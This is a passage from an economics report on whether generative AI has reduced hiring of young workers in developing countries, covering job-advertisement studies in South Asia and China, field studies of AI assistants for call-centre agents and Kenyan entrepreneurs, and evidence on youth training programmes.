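| The same, with faster growth of skilled services | just over 30% |
| 10% become exposed each year, including much manual work | more than 50% |

In the last case, three-quarters of all occupations would be exposed by 2035, including many in factories and farming. The share of workers exposed would be lower, because the unexposed occupations employ a lot of people in poor countries.

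These illustrations show what different speeds would imply, and the World Bank considers the slower spread more likely. The illustrations also treat all exposed jobs alike, although machines for physical work cost much more than office software, and few employers in the poorest countries would find the machines worthwhile at local wages.

Automation in factories abroad may threaten young manual workers more than automation at home. If a robot could sew a whole shirt unaided, garment factories in Bangladesh could lose export orders to high-wage countries long before robots became cheaper than workers in Dhaka.

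## Has generative AI reduced hiring of young workers in developing countries?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employers in South Asia and China have advertised fewer office jobs that generative AI can do than earlier trends would suggest, and entry-level jobs account for much of the shortfall. Economists have found no clear fall across developing countries as a whole. Nearly all the evidence comes from online job advertisements, which miss most of the work that young people find in poor countries. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, just after many technology firms had hired heavily, so AI may explain only part of the shortfall.

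### How many employers use AI

In April 2025, nearly 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, 4.7 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 0.7 per cent in low-income countries. Nayyar, Siddharth and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Reproducibility package for World Development Report 2026*, using website traffic data from the company Semrush. Semrush counts internet addresses, so someone who uses ChatGPT both at home and at work may be counted twice, which inflates the figures most in rich countries. It also misses much of the traffic in China. The true gap is therefore probably smaller, though still large.

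What individuals do on their phones says little about employers. In 2026 the World Bank surveyed formal firms with at least five workers in India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, and in the United States for comparison. It asked about chatbots, and also about AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) and other AI that automates a whole process. The shares of firms using each were:

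| Firms | Chatbots, six developing countries | Chatbots, United States | Agents or automation, six developing countries | Agents or automation, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20% | 34% | 10% | 24% |
| 5 to 19 workers | 17% | 24% | 8% | 14% |
| 20 or more workers | 27% | 51% | 14% | 42% |

The gap is widest among larger firms, and it is wider for automation than for chatbots. Automation matters more for hiring because software that processes invoices from start to finish can remove the need to hire a clerk, while a chatbot that drafts an email saves a clerk a few minutes. Much of the AI use in developing countries is basic. In Nigeria, 21 per cent of firms that keep their records mainly by hand use AI, usually a chatbot on a phone.

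Other surveys give higher figures because they cover more modern firms. About 40 per cent of the 2,200 companies in the World Bank's *How AI travels* reported some use of AI in June 2025. All had backing from the Bank's private-sector arm or from investment funds it supports, so they are not typical. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper with data up to February 2026, measures how unevenly the value of AI use is spread within each country. Its index is close to 1.0 in developing economies, where a small group of professionals gets most of the value. The index averages 0.4 to 0.5 in high-income countries and is falling in many of them.

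So few firms automate that a large effect on total hiring would be surprising. Suppose all firms normally hire the same number of people, and those that use agents or automation cut recruitment by a fifth. If 10 per cent of firms automate, total recruitment falls by 2 per cent. At the larger firms' rate of 14 per cent, it falls by 2.8 per cent. Economists would struggle to detect such a small change in noisy data. But the calculation leaves out jobs lost when foreign clients automate.

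### Job advertisements in 84 countries

Economists estimate the effect of AI on hiring by comparing advertisements for jobs that AI can do with advertisements for other jobs, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They assume that the two would have kept moving together without ChatGPT, and treat any gap that opens afterwards as the effect of AI. Because the method measures a relative change, it can show a fall even when advertisements for the jobs that AI can do have risen. Suppose that monthly advertisements for call-centre agents rise from 1,000 to 1,100 while those for machine operators rise from 1,000 to 1,400. The estimated effect would be a 21 per cent fall in advertisements for call-centre agents (1,100 ÷ 1,400 = 0.79).

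Huang and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to 84 economies, half of them high-income, for the years 2021 to 2025. After ChatGPT appeared, advertisements for the jobs AI could most easily take over clearly fell in high-income countries. The estimated fall in the other countries was much smaller and not statistically significant.

The result fits the low rates of adoption, but it does not rule out serious losses in some places. An average for 42 countries can hide a large fall in two or three of them, most likely those with many outsourced office jobs. The data for developing countries are also not fully representative.

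### South Asia: fewer openings for replaceable beginners

The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) has the most detailed evidence for a developing region. It uses 28 million job listings from 2020 to 2025, most of them for white-collar work in Indian cities. It scores each occupation on how much of the work AI could do and on how much the job still needs a person, for example to meet people or take responsibility for decisions.

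Monthly job listings fell by about 20 per cent, relative to other jobs, in the occupations where AI could do the largest share of the work and people were needed least, such as call-centre work and software development. Listings for call-centre agents fell by 24 per cent compared with those for machine operators. AI can also do much of the work of lawyers, teachers and architects, but people are needed more in these jobs, and listings for them followed much the same trend as those for less exposed jobs.

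These falls are relative. Listings for the most exposed and replaceable occupations still grew by 41 per cent on average, compared with 96 per cent for the least exposed. A young person looking for a call-centre job in Bangalore may therefore have found more advertisements than a few years earlier, but far fewer than if call centres had expanded as fast as other employers.

The World Bank also broke the results down by schooling and experience:

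- Among jobs that required only secondary education, listings fell by 24 per cent in highly exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Among jobs that required a degree, there was no change.
- Listings for entry-level jobs as exposed as a software developer's grew 21 per cent more slowly than those for entry-level jobs as exposed as an electrician's. Senior jobs showed no such gap.

"Entry-level" here seems to mean up to five years' experience, so the second result covers people in their second or third job as well as first-time jobseekers. The first result is more relevant to young people who left school without a degree and hoped for office work. The effect on new graduates is less clear. Software development, where most workers have degrees, is one of the worst-hit occupations, but the results by education show no fall for graduates as a group.

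Another World Bank analysis, of about 196,000 South Asian firms, found that after ChatGPT appeared, hiring at more exposed firms fell by only 1.6 per cent relative to less exposed ones. This is compatible with the 20 per cent fall for the most replaceable jobs, because a firm's total hiring also includes guards, sales managers and drivers. The fall was larger in firms with foreign owners or customers, perhaps because multinationals can move automated work to another country fairly easily, or because purely local firms have been slower to adopt AI.

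Demand for people with AI skills grew at the same time. The share of South Asian listings that asked for such skills rose from 2.9 per cent in January 2023 to 6.5 per cent in March 2025, and these jobs paid about 28 per cent more than similar ones. Few beginners are likely to qualify for them. The IMF economist Divya Kirti said at the 2026 meetings of the IMF and the World Bank that hiring demand had fallen by about 10 per cent in jobs where AI was more useful, but that employers still wanted people in those jobs who could use AI to do more. Xinhua's Liu (2026) reported this in *AI reshapes global labor market, opens new paths to entrepreneurship* but did not say which countries the 10 per cent figure covers.

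### China: a fall that took months to appear

In *Generative artificial intelligence causes displacement for white-collar workers*, Hu, Liu and colleagues studied more than a million job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 on Zhaopin, a large Chinese recruitment site. They scored about 50 broad occupations for exposure to generative AI, from 0.09 for home and community services to 0.88 for finance, audit and tax. They estimated how much advertisements fell as exposure increased across occupations.

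The size of the effect is easiest to see by comparing two occupations. Customer service scores 0.79 and transport 0.26, a difference of 0.53. In one version of the estimates, which measures advertisements against their August 2022 level, the effect of exposure in the last period was −0.214. Multiplying it by 0.53 gives a shortfall of about 11 percentage points for customer service. Hu and colleagues also calculate a second estimate that uses another exposure index to correct for errors in theirs:

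| Period | Shortfall in customer service, simple estimate | Shortfall, corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 to February 2023 | 1 point | 2 points |
| March to June 2023 | 4 points | 14 points |
| July to October 2023 | 12 points | 24 points |
| November 2023 to February 2024 | 11 points | 25 points |

The two figures in the first row and the simple estimate in the second are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The size of the estimates also depends on the starting month. Starting in September 2022 instead of August changes the shortfalls in the last row to 9 and 20 points.

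The delay makes AI a more believable cause. Firms need time to try out new software and change how they work. OpenAI also did not offer ChatGPT in China, where domestic chatbots reached the public during 2023. The losses were concentrated in entry-level and high-wage jobs, and among highly educated workers. They were also larger in big, rich cities, where wages are higher.

The study is less successful in ruling out other causes. Hu and colleagues adjust for each industry's output, but output explains far less than 1 per cent of the variation in advertisements in their data, so the adjustment removes very little. The second exposure index does not solve this problem, because it also gives office jobs high scores, and anything else that reduced office hiring would look like an effect of AI. The results hold when they exclude education and car manufacturing, two industries that policy changes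 had affected. But estate agents and other property workers have an exposure score of 0.72, and China's housing slump was also reducing demand for them.

Some of the exposure scores are also odd. Clothing and textile work scores 0.70, almost the same as law, probably because the category combines designers with production workers. A sewing-machine operator would score close to zero on the ILO's index.

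Other Chinese sources agree about which workers have been harmed. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, said in Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) that companies preferred freezing or reducing recruitment to dismissing staff, and that total employment had remained stable. Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market* describes a ShanghaiTech University report that finds pressure on jobs requiring one to three years' experience but expects no lasting unemployment crisis. Li's China Daily article *Large language models affecting jobs* (2025) reports that recruitment fell between 2022 and 2024 in the occupations most affected. That finding comes from Peking University and Zhaopin, so it is not independent of Hu and colleagues' study.

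New AI jobs do not make up for this loss if beginners cannot get them. According to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026), these jobs require technical skills that outsiders find hard to acquire, and universities adapted their courses to language models only in 2025. Students who started their degrees in 2023 had to teach themselves much of what employers now want.

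### Why online advertisements cover so few jobs

Online job advertisements miss much of the hiring in South Asia. Employers pay for them only when they want strangers to apply and expect them to look online. A garment factory in Dhaka can put a notice on its gate instead, and a shopkeeper can hire through family. About 90 per cent of South Asian workers are in informal employment, and most of them never saw an advertisement for the work they do.

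Gaps in job listings matter less for studying AI, because the jobs that software can do are mostly office jobs, which city employers do advertise. The listings provide much less information about what happens to people who don't find those jobs. If a young woman in Lahore can't find clerical work and starts giving private lessons, the listings show one fewer vacancy but don't show what she did instead.

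Growth in online recruitment can also distort the comparison between occupations. In South Asia, listings in the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between August 2020 and early 2025. The number of electricians and machine operators cannot have grown nearly that fast. Some of the growth in listings was recovery from the pandemic, and some probably came from employers who used to recruit by word of mouth starting to advertise online, as software firms had done for years. If factories moved their recruitment online between 2022 and 2025, listings for software developers would have fallen behind those for factory workers even without AI.

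Job advertisements are also an imperfect measure of hiring. One listing may cover fifty vacancies, while another may stay open for months without being filled. Large Indian IT companies also recruit many of their graduates directly from colleges without needing to advertise publicly, so the listings may miss the jobs in which software developers start their careers.

### Indian IT firms

India's IT and outsourcing industry employed 5.4 million people in 2023 and produced 7.5 per cent of the country's GDP. According to the World Bank, listings for business services jobs across South Asia grew 35 per cent more slowly than other listings after ChatGPT appeared, and advertised pay for these jobs fell by 8 per cent relative to other jobs. By March 2025, employers asked for AI skills in 12 per cent of business services listings, compared with 4 per cent of other listings.

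Yet India's exports of technology services kept growing rapidly until at least mid-2025. Labour-saving software would produce this combination of rising sales and weaker hiring. Suppose a firm has 60 junior programmers and its export orders grow by 15 per cent. Without AI it would need 69. If coding software saves a fifth of their time, it needs about 55, so it stops recruiting and does not replace the first few who leave. The World Bank treats the growth in exports as early evidence that the technology firms themselves are becoming more productive. If foreign clients were using AI to do the work at home, exports should have suffered.

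Overhiring during the pandemic boom is another possible explanation. If the firm had hired 75 juniors when it needed only 60, it could also meet 15 per cent more orders without recruiting anyone. The difference matters for the next graduates, because a firm with idle staff starts recruiting again once growth has given them enough work, but a firm with better software permanently needs fewer juniors for each order.

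The industry may also be moving towards more skilled work. Indian firms increasingly sell research and analysis as well as back-office services, and AI is more likely to assist researchers and analysts than to replace them. This shift could protect the industry's revenue while reducing the number of jobs for new graduates.

### Call centres and freelancers

Figures on call-centre employment seem to conflict. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that global call-centre employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. But the Philippine industry association says its contact-centre and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). That would be growth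 of nearly 5 per cent, based on the World Bank's figure of 1.3 million workers in Philippine outsourcing.

Both counts can be right. The global decline began in rich countries, and a client that automates may also move its remaining calls abroad. Suppose an American bank has 100 agents in Ohio. It installs software to handle 40 per cent of their calls and moves the rest to Manila. The world then has 40 fewer call-centre jobs, and the Philippines has 60 more. But once the bank has no agents left in Ohio, any further automation will cut jobs in Manila.

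The two counts also cover different work, since the Philippine one includes back offices as well as call centres. An industry association also has an interest in reporting growth. Neither count separates beginners from experienced staff. Because many agents leave each year, call centres have to recruit steadily to stay the same size, so a growing industry is still likely to offer many first jobs. But if software handles the easy calls, firms may prefer applicants who can already deal with the hard ones.

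In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the people who moved on from call-centre work took other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. These workers probably compete with school-leavers for some of those jobs.

Freelancers who find work through online platforms have even less protection. Many young South Asians with a moderate education earn money by writing, designing or doing small digital tasks for clients abroad, and this work does not appear in the job listings. Clients who used to pay a freelancer for a logo can now produce one with AI in seconds. Studies cited by the World Bank find that AI has already reduced the work available to online writers and designers.

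### What has happened in the United States

Evidence from the United States gives some idea of what could happen elsewhere, because the country has better data and its employers use AI more. Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, studied 285 million American job advertisements and found that those for the most replaceable occupations fell by about 12 per cent on average after ChatGPT appeared, and by more for entry-level jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in a paper of August 2026 whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19 per cent below that of their peers. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, which follows 62 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, finds that junior employment fell sharply at firms after they adopted generative AI. However, the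 NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*, which summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, reports that about 70 per cent of their firms used AI but that the effects on employment were small so far. These findings may be compatible, because executives who answer for a whole firm may not notice that it has hired fewer trainees.

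### Interest rates, over-hiring and export demand

The American central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022 and India's in May, months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates tend to hurt start-ups and new software projects early, because they spend money long before they earn any. The standard comparison between occupations cannot remove this effect, because software developers are highly exposed to AI and their jobs also depend more on low interest rates than electricians' jobs do. A rise in rates would therefore reduce listings for developers relative to those for electricians.

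In the South Asian data, listings for lawyers and architects did not fall behind, as they should have if higher interest rates had hurt office work in general. But these professions mostly serve local clients, while Indian software firms and call centres sell much of their work to foreign companies, including American technology firms that were cutting costs in 2022 and 2023. The listings are therefore evidence against a general slump in office work, but not against a slump among technology clients.

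The timing also raises doubts about AI's role in South Asia, where listings for exposed jobs dropped immediately after November 2022. Few firms could have reorganised their call centres within weeks of the release of an experimental chatbot. Some managers may have paused recruitment because they expected AI to take over the work, but a sudden fall fits better with problems that had already begun. In China, the gap took several months to appear and then grew, so the timing points more clearly to AI.

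Over-hiring during the pandemic could also explain why beginners suffered most. A company with too many staff, for whatever reason, usually stops recruiting trainees before it dismisses anyone. The fact that losses were concentrated in entry-level jobs is therefore weak evidence that AI caused them, although many accounts treat it as strong.

Weak export demand is the least convincing of the rival explanations, at least for India, where technology exports kept growing. Jacques notes that the world economy is growing about a third more slowly than around 2000, which makes it harder for young people to find any kind of work. But a slowdown over 25 years cannot explain why listings for call-centre agents fell behind those for machine operators in a few months. He also cites a July 2026 ILO study that found little evidence yet of widespread job losses in Southeast Asia, although generative AI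 could affect the work of nearly 80 million people there.

Researchers could better separate these causes by comparing firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, as the American study of 62 million workers does. For India or the Philippines, they would need records that link workers to their employers and include people hired straight from college. Future hiring trends could also help. If expensive credit and over-hiring were the main causes, recruitment of beginners should recover as interest rates fall and firms run out of spare staff. If AI was the main cause, the gap should widen as more firms move from chatbots to automation, and widen most in the cities and industries with the highest wages.

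## Can AI help inexperienced workers get and do better jobs?

AI software that lets employers need fewer beginners can also make beginners better at their jobs. In a study of call-centre agents, most of them in the Philippines, a generative AI assistant helped new and weaker agents far more than experienced ones. In Kenya, however, an AI adviser seems to have harmed the weakest small businesses. Neither study measured whether AI helped inexperienced people get jobs.

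### How software could open jobs to beginners

Software that supplies expertise can open a job to people who lack it, as navigation apps did for taxi driving. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), AI adds abilities that are relatively scarce in developing countries. Radiologists, for example, are scarcest in low- and lower-middle-income countries. If software checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis, a clinic mainly needs someone to take the X-rays, which requires much less training than reading them.

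Cheaper services may also attract new customers. Suppose a bookkeeper charges each shop 30 dollars a month, which only 100 of a town's 1,000 shops can afford. If each bookkeeper serves 20 shops, the town has five of them. With AI software, a school-leaver with a few weeks' training might serve 60 shops at 8 dollars a month each. If 600 shops sign up, the town needs ten of these assistants. If only 200 do, it needs three or four, which is fewer jobs than before.

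PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026), an analysis of job advertisements, classes about half of advertised jobs as ones where AI reduces the expertise required. One is managing child care services, where AI can help with budgets and regulations. Advertisements for these managers have more than doubled since 2019, which PwC attributes partly to unmet demand for child care, but the managers' wages have grown by only 8 per cent. Some of the growth probably came before generative AI.

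Between 2018 and 2025, advertisements for jobs in which AI reduces the expertise needed grew by 17 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for jobs in which AI increases it. Advertised pay for the first group also rose more slowly. These figures cover only six countries, so they are weak evidence about poor countries, but they suggest that easier entry may come with slower wage growth.

### An AI assistant for call-centre agents

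Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by text chat for a large American software company. About 89 per cent worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines. An assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, monitored each chat and suggested replies that the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to those of the best agents, so it could pass their methods on to others.

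Agents had to take a three-hour course before they could use the assistant, and only two people taught it, so colleagues on the same team got access at different times. The share of the average team with the assistant rose from 5 per cent in October 2020 to 70 per cent in January 2021. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare agents who had it with similar agents who were still waiting.

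Managers decided which agents would get the assistant first, and they tended to choose those who were already doing better. The researchers therefore compared agents with their own earlier records, which reduced the estimated gain from 24 to 15 per cent. Agents had been solving about two customers' problems an hour, and the assistant added 0.3. A pilot with about 50 agents, half of them chosen at random to use it, gave similar results.

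With an AI assistant, the least skilled fifth of customer-support agents solved 36 per cent more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly. New agents solved about 1.8 problems an hour at first. Those with the assistant reached 2.5 after two months, while those without it took eight to ten months. The assistant also improved agents' written English, especially outside the United States. This could affect hiring, because weak English keeps many school-leavers out of call centres.

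The best agents solved slightly fewer customer problems and received slightly lower satisfaction scores, perhaps because they accepted suggestions that were worse than their own replies. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, also provides evidence that generative AI can disrupt top agents' routines.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured agents' time in the job, not their age, and studied only people who had already been hired. They had no data on wages, the company's overall demand for workers or the skills of the people it recruited.

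### An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya

Most young workers in poor countries have no employer to give them an AI assistant, so a tool that helps people run their own businesses could reach more of them. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, tested such a tool with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. They gave a randomly chosen group access to a business adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and compared that group's revenues and profits with those of the others.

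On average, the adviser had no detectable effect. But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, shows that entrepreneurs whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10 per cent worse because of the adviser, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15 per cent.

The two groups asked similar questions and received similar advice but acted on different parts of it. For example, an adviser might tell two women who sell cooked food to cut prices, advertise more and drop dishes that sell badly. A seller who knows what each dish costs her might drop two of them, while one who doesn't might cut her prices until she loses money on every plate. Choosing between suggestions takes business judgement, and the weaker entrepreneurs probably had less of it.

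AI may have helped the weakest workers in the call centre but not in Kenya because the work was different. The call-centre assistant suggested replies for a single kind of conversation, using the methods of people who were good at that job. An agent could see within minutes whether a reply had helped, and had a manager to ask. Running a business involves many open-ended problems, and an owner may not learn for months that a decision was wrong. If this explanation is right, AI will help beginners most in jobs with narrow tasks and quick feedback, but narrow tasks are also the easiest to automate fully.

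### Why better beginners can mean fewer beginners

The call-centre results could mean either more or fewer jobs for beginners. Suppose a company needs to solve 250 problems an hour. Without the assistant, it needs 139 beginners solving 1.8 problems an hour each, or 100 experienced agents solving 2.5. With the assistant, 100 beginners can do the work after two months of practice. The company has less reason to insist on experience, but it needs 28 per cent fewer beginners for the same work. Beginners as a group gain jobs only if they replace experienced agents or the company's work grows by more than 39 per cent.

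New agents with the assistant were also less likely to quit, which leaves fewer openings for others, as in the German factories that adopted robots. By one industry estimate, 60 per cent of call-centre agents leave each year, so a centre with 1,000 agents recruits 600 replacements. If a 15 per cent rise in productivity means it needs only 870 agents, and the share who leave falls to 50 per cent, it eventually recruits 435 a year.

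Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that firms might respond either by hiring more novices or by looking for AI that replaces them. The second option has become more realistic since their study, because the assistant in 2020 could only suggest replies, while firms can now buy AI agents that deal with customers themselves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite a 2024 review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than AI working alone. Where that is true, an employer gains nothing by having a beginner work with the AI.

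In a PwC survey, 49 per cent of chief executives expected AI to reduce their hiring of junior staff over the next three years, while 12 per cent expected it to reduce senior hiring. Executives may change their minds if the software disappoints them.

### What beginners learn from routine work

Beginners also learn the job by doing routine tasks. A trainee accountant who matches hundreds of invoices to payments learns what a normal invoice looks like, so she may later notice a false one. The World Bank warns that AI can replace the knowledge people bring from school but not yet the judgement that comes from years of practice. If firms stop hiring beginners, they may eventually run short of people who can correct AI's mistakes.

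A single firm has little reason to train beginners when software can do their work for much less. Suppose a trainee costs 1,800 dollars a year and does work worth 1,500. Her employer loses 300 dollars, which it can recover if she stays and becomes more useful. If software can do the same work for 240 dollars, employing her costs 1,560 dollars more than using the software. The firm may never recover this, because she can take her skills to another employer. In poor countries, it may help trainees that other employers often cannot tell how skilled they are. The World Bank cites research showing that firms invest more in training under these conditions, presumably because trained workers find it harder to leave for better pay.

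The call-centre study provides some evidence that people can learn from AI. When the assistant broke down, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it. The improvement appeared only among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start. Breakdowns were rare, though, so the estimates are imprecise, and customers may have asked different questions at those times.

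Most of the evidence that AI weakens skills comes from education. The World Bank describes a 2026 study by Strömberg, Lei and Wu of Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12. In the six months after pupils started using AI, their homework marks rose by 18 per cent, but their marks in monthly classroom exams fell by 20 per cent. Exam marks fell less for pupils who kept spending as much time on homework. Pupils who started using AI later did not see the same large fall, which may be because pupils, parents or teachers had learned to use it better.

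Pupils who hand in an AI's answer can skip the thinking the homework was meant to prompt, but the call-centre agents still had to work out what was wrong, choose a reply and deal with the customer's reaction. A beginner is more likely to learn from an assistant that leaves these steps to her. The World Bank notes that most experiments on AI and thinking have been small and short, and most took place in schools and universities in rich countries, so they do not show how much a clerk in Accra would forget, or fail to learn, over several years.

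### Are employers asking for more experience?

The ILO's 2026 report on youth employment describes "job experience inflation", in which employers increasingly use experience to filter applicants for entry-level jobs. According to Altiorem, the report also finds that more than half of the new skills required in occupations exposed to AI are usually associated with experienced workers.

That figure probably comes from PwC, whose own figure is very similar and covers only American job advertisements. In the entry-level jobs most exposed to AI, 52 per cent of newly required skills were traditionally senior ones, compared with 7 per cent in the least exposed jobs. PwC counted a skill as traditionally senior if it was common in 2019 advertisements for experienced staff but almost absent from those for beginners. Examples include managing people, mentoring and making decisions based on data. The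 52 per cent is a share of only the skills that employers added, so most of what they ask for may not have changed.

PwC also found that exposed entry-level jobs that now require many senior skills grew by 35 per cent between 2019 and 2025, while other exposed entry-level jobs declined by 10 per cent. It concludes that young people should learn such skills earlier. But part of this difference may come from PwC's method, which counts a skill as new to an occupation only if more than ten entry-level advertisements mention it. An occupation with more advertisements passes that threshold more easily, so growing occupations could appear to require more senior skills even if the typical advertisement had not changed.

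Employers can also raise their requirements for reasons unrelated to AI. Sara Elder, a youth employment expert at the ILO, told the German broadcaster DW that slow job creation matters more than AI, and that employers make the problem worse by raising their hiring criteria. When hundreds of people apply for five jobs, asking for two years' experience quickly shortens the list.

AI may lead employers to rely more on previous jobs and personal recommendations by making written applications less informative. The World Bank cites a study of a teaching fellowship in Ghana in which, a few months after ChatGPT's release, detection software flagged at least one essay from 60 per cent of applicants as AI-generated. Such software makes mistakes. Reviewers still gave good essays higher marks, but the advantage was smaller when they suspected that AI had written them. This leaves capable young people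 without experience with one less way to show their ability.

### What a better study would measure

Higher output per beginner fits both the hopeful and the pessimistic argument, so researchers also need to measure hiring and later careers. The two arguments predict different results:

| Measure | If AI opens jobs to beginners | If AI closes them |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits without experience, relative to similar firms without the tool | More | Fewer |
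| Schooling and experience that firms require | Less | More |
| Beginners' work when the tool is switched off | Improves over time | Improves little or gets worse |
| Beginners' jobs and pay five years later | Skilled work at higher pay | The same work, or none |

AI may help inexperienced workers get jobs without helping them move into better ones. For example, a clinic might hire more assistants who never learn enough to become nurses, which would be good for school-leavers at first but less so ten years later.

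Researchers would have to give the AI tool to randomly chosen firms and compare them with firms without it to measure its effect on recruitment. Giving it to half the agents in one office would show only how it affects their output, because the manager recruits for the whole office. Researchers would also need to check whether firms with the tool grew only by taking customers from those without it.

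Finally, they would have to re-interview rejected applicants several years later, because many of them would not appear in social security records.

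## Do training and job-search programmes help young people when jobs are scarce?

A firm that trains a beginner may lose her to a competitor, so governments often pay for training themselves. Worries about automation have given them another reason to do so. The World Bank and its client governments spent nearly a billion dollars a year on skills courses between 2002 and 2012. Economists call these courses and job-search help active labour market programmes, meaning public help to find or keep work. Both work best if firms have vacancies that young people cannot fill or do not know about. If there are few vacancies, a course may change who gets hired without adding any jobs.

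### What an average course achieves

*How Effective Are Active Labor Market Policies in Developing Countries?* (McKenzie, 2017) reviews trials in which researchers offered help to randomly chosen applicants and compared them with the rest. In nine trials of vocational courses, the offer raised employment by an average of 2.3 percentage points. The effect was statistically significant in only three of the nine.

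Suppose a government trains 1,000 young people, of whom 480 would have found work anyway. If the course raises the employment rate by two percentage points, 500 find work, which means the government trains 50 people for each extra job. At 1,000 dollars a person, each extra job costs 50,000 dollars. McKenzie estimates that an extra job costs 17,000 to 60,000 dollars, since most of the courses cost 500 to 1,700 dollars a person.

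Some trainees would have found work anyway but earn more because of the course, so the cost per job leaves out part of the benefit. Average earnings across everyone rose by 19 dollars a month. The courses cost about 50 times that, so the gain would have to last more than four years to cover the cost.

These results are roughly what a short course can be expected to achieve. An extra year of schooling raises earnings by about 10 per cent on average, and three months of carpentry lessons are unlikely to do more. Trainees and officials expect larger effects, however. In Türkiye, trainees expected a course to raise their chance of having a job by 32 percentage points and employment office staff expected 24, but the actual effect was 2 points.

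*Job Training and Job Search Assistance Policies in Developing Countries* (Carranza and McKenzie, 2023) reports a newer average by Agarwal and Mani, who added 14 recent studies and found that programmes raised employment by 4 percentage points, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. At that rate, a government trains 25 people for each extra person in work. However, many of these programmes were small or run by charities. In five government schemes that trained at least 5,000 people a year, the gain was 2 points or less, except among women in Colombia.

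Most trials are too small to show whether training and job-search programmes raise employment. The World Bank's *The Iron Law of ALMPs*, a blog post in which McKenzie summarises his review, counts 17 trials out of 22 with no statistically significant effect on employment. If 13 per cent of people would have found work without the programme, a trial needs about 6,400 people in each group to detect a two-point gain reliably, and none was that large. The typical trial also lost contact with 18 per cent of its participants, who may have done better or worse than the rest. A programme could therefore have produced a small gain even if its trial found no significant effect.

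*Do Youth Employment Programs Improve Labor Market Outcomes?*, by Kluve, Puerto and colleagues, combines 113 evaluations from 1990 to 2014, 48 of them from low- and middle-income countries. About a third of the estimates were positive and statistically significant. The average effect on employment was 0.05 standard deviations, which is 2.5 percentage points in a group where half the people would have had work without the programme.

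Kluve and colleagues found that programmes had larger effects in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones, even after allowing for differences in design. Their results are more encouraging than McKenzie's, but their review also includes evaluations without random assignment and programmes that help people start businesses. Neither review suggests that an ordinary course greatly improves young people's prospects.

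### What the better programmes did

Kluve and colleagues found that how organisers ran a programme mattered more than its type. Where organisers monitored participants or gave them incentives to finish, 41 per cent of the estimated effects were positive and significant, compared with 17 per cent in other programmes. Programmes also did better if they matched services to participants' needs or paid training providers according to results. A review by Levy Yeyati et al. likewise links success to individual follow-up, monetary incentives and programme length. The programmes compared differ in many ways, so copying one feature may not produce the same gain.

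Some people face several obstacles at once, and removing only one does little. In Bangladesh, a month's training for garment work had a much larger effect when the organisers also helped trainees move to the cities where the factories were.

Governments have also tried letting employers decide what courses teach. In Colombia, a programme that combined classes from private providers with work in firms raised the share of trainees in formal jobs by 3.8 percentage points up to a decade later. In Türkiye, privately run courses did better than public ones at first, but the difference disappeared within three years. Governments could also pay providers for each trainee who finds a job, but Carranza and McKenzie point out that many governments cannot check the results, and that the payments often reward only short-term jobs.

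Well-designed training may lead to better jobs without increasing employment. Frohnweiler et al. (2026) ran a randomised trial of a training programme in Ghana with several features that earlier research recommends. The programme improved participants' jobs and quality of life and helped them move into different occupations, but it had no effect on whether they worked. The people involved in the programme remained too optimistic even after seeing the results.

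### Classrooms or workplaces: a trial in Uganda

Alfonsi, Bandiera and colleagues (*Tackling Youth Unemployment*, 2020) compared courses in vocational schools with training inside small firms. They recruited 1,714 poor Ugandans, aged 20 on average, and randomly offered some of them six months of training in one of eight trades, such as plumbing, welding, hairdressing or catering. The charity BRAC paid five well-regarded schools to teach one group, at a cost of 470 dollars a person. For another group, BRAC offered firms 50 dollars a month to take on a trainee, who received 38 dollars of it.

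Of those offered a school place, 68 per cent started the course. Only 24 per cent of those offered firm training ended up in a firm, mainly because owners declined to take part. Most of the owners who declined said that the subsidy did not cover the cost of training someone. The averages over the three years after training were:

| Effect of the offer, compared with people offered no training | Vocational school | Firm |
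|---|---|---|
| Share in paid work (44% without training) | +9 points | +6 points |
| Monthly earnings | +25% | no gain |
| Rate of return, if the gains last 15 years | 22% a year | negative |
| Rate of return for those who actually trained | 33% a year | 25% a year |

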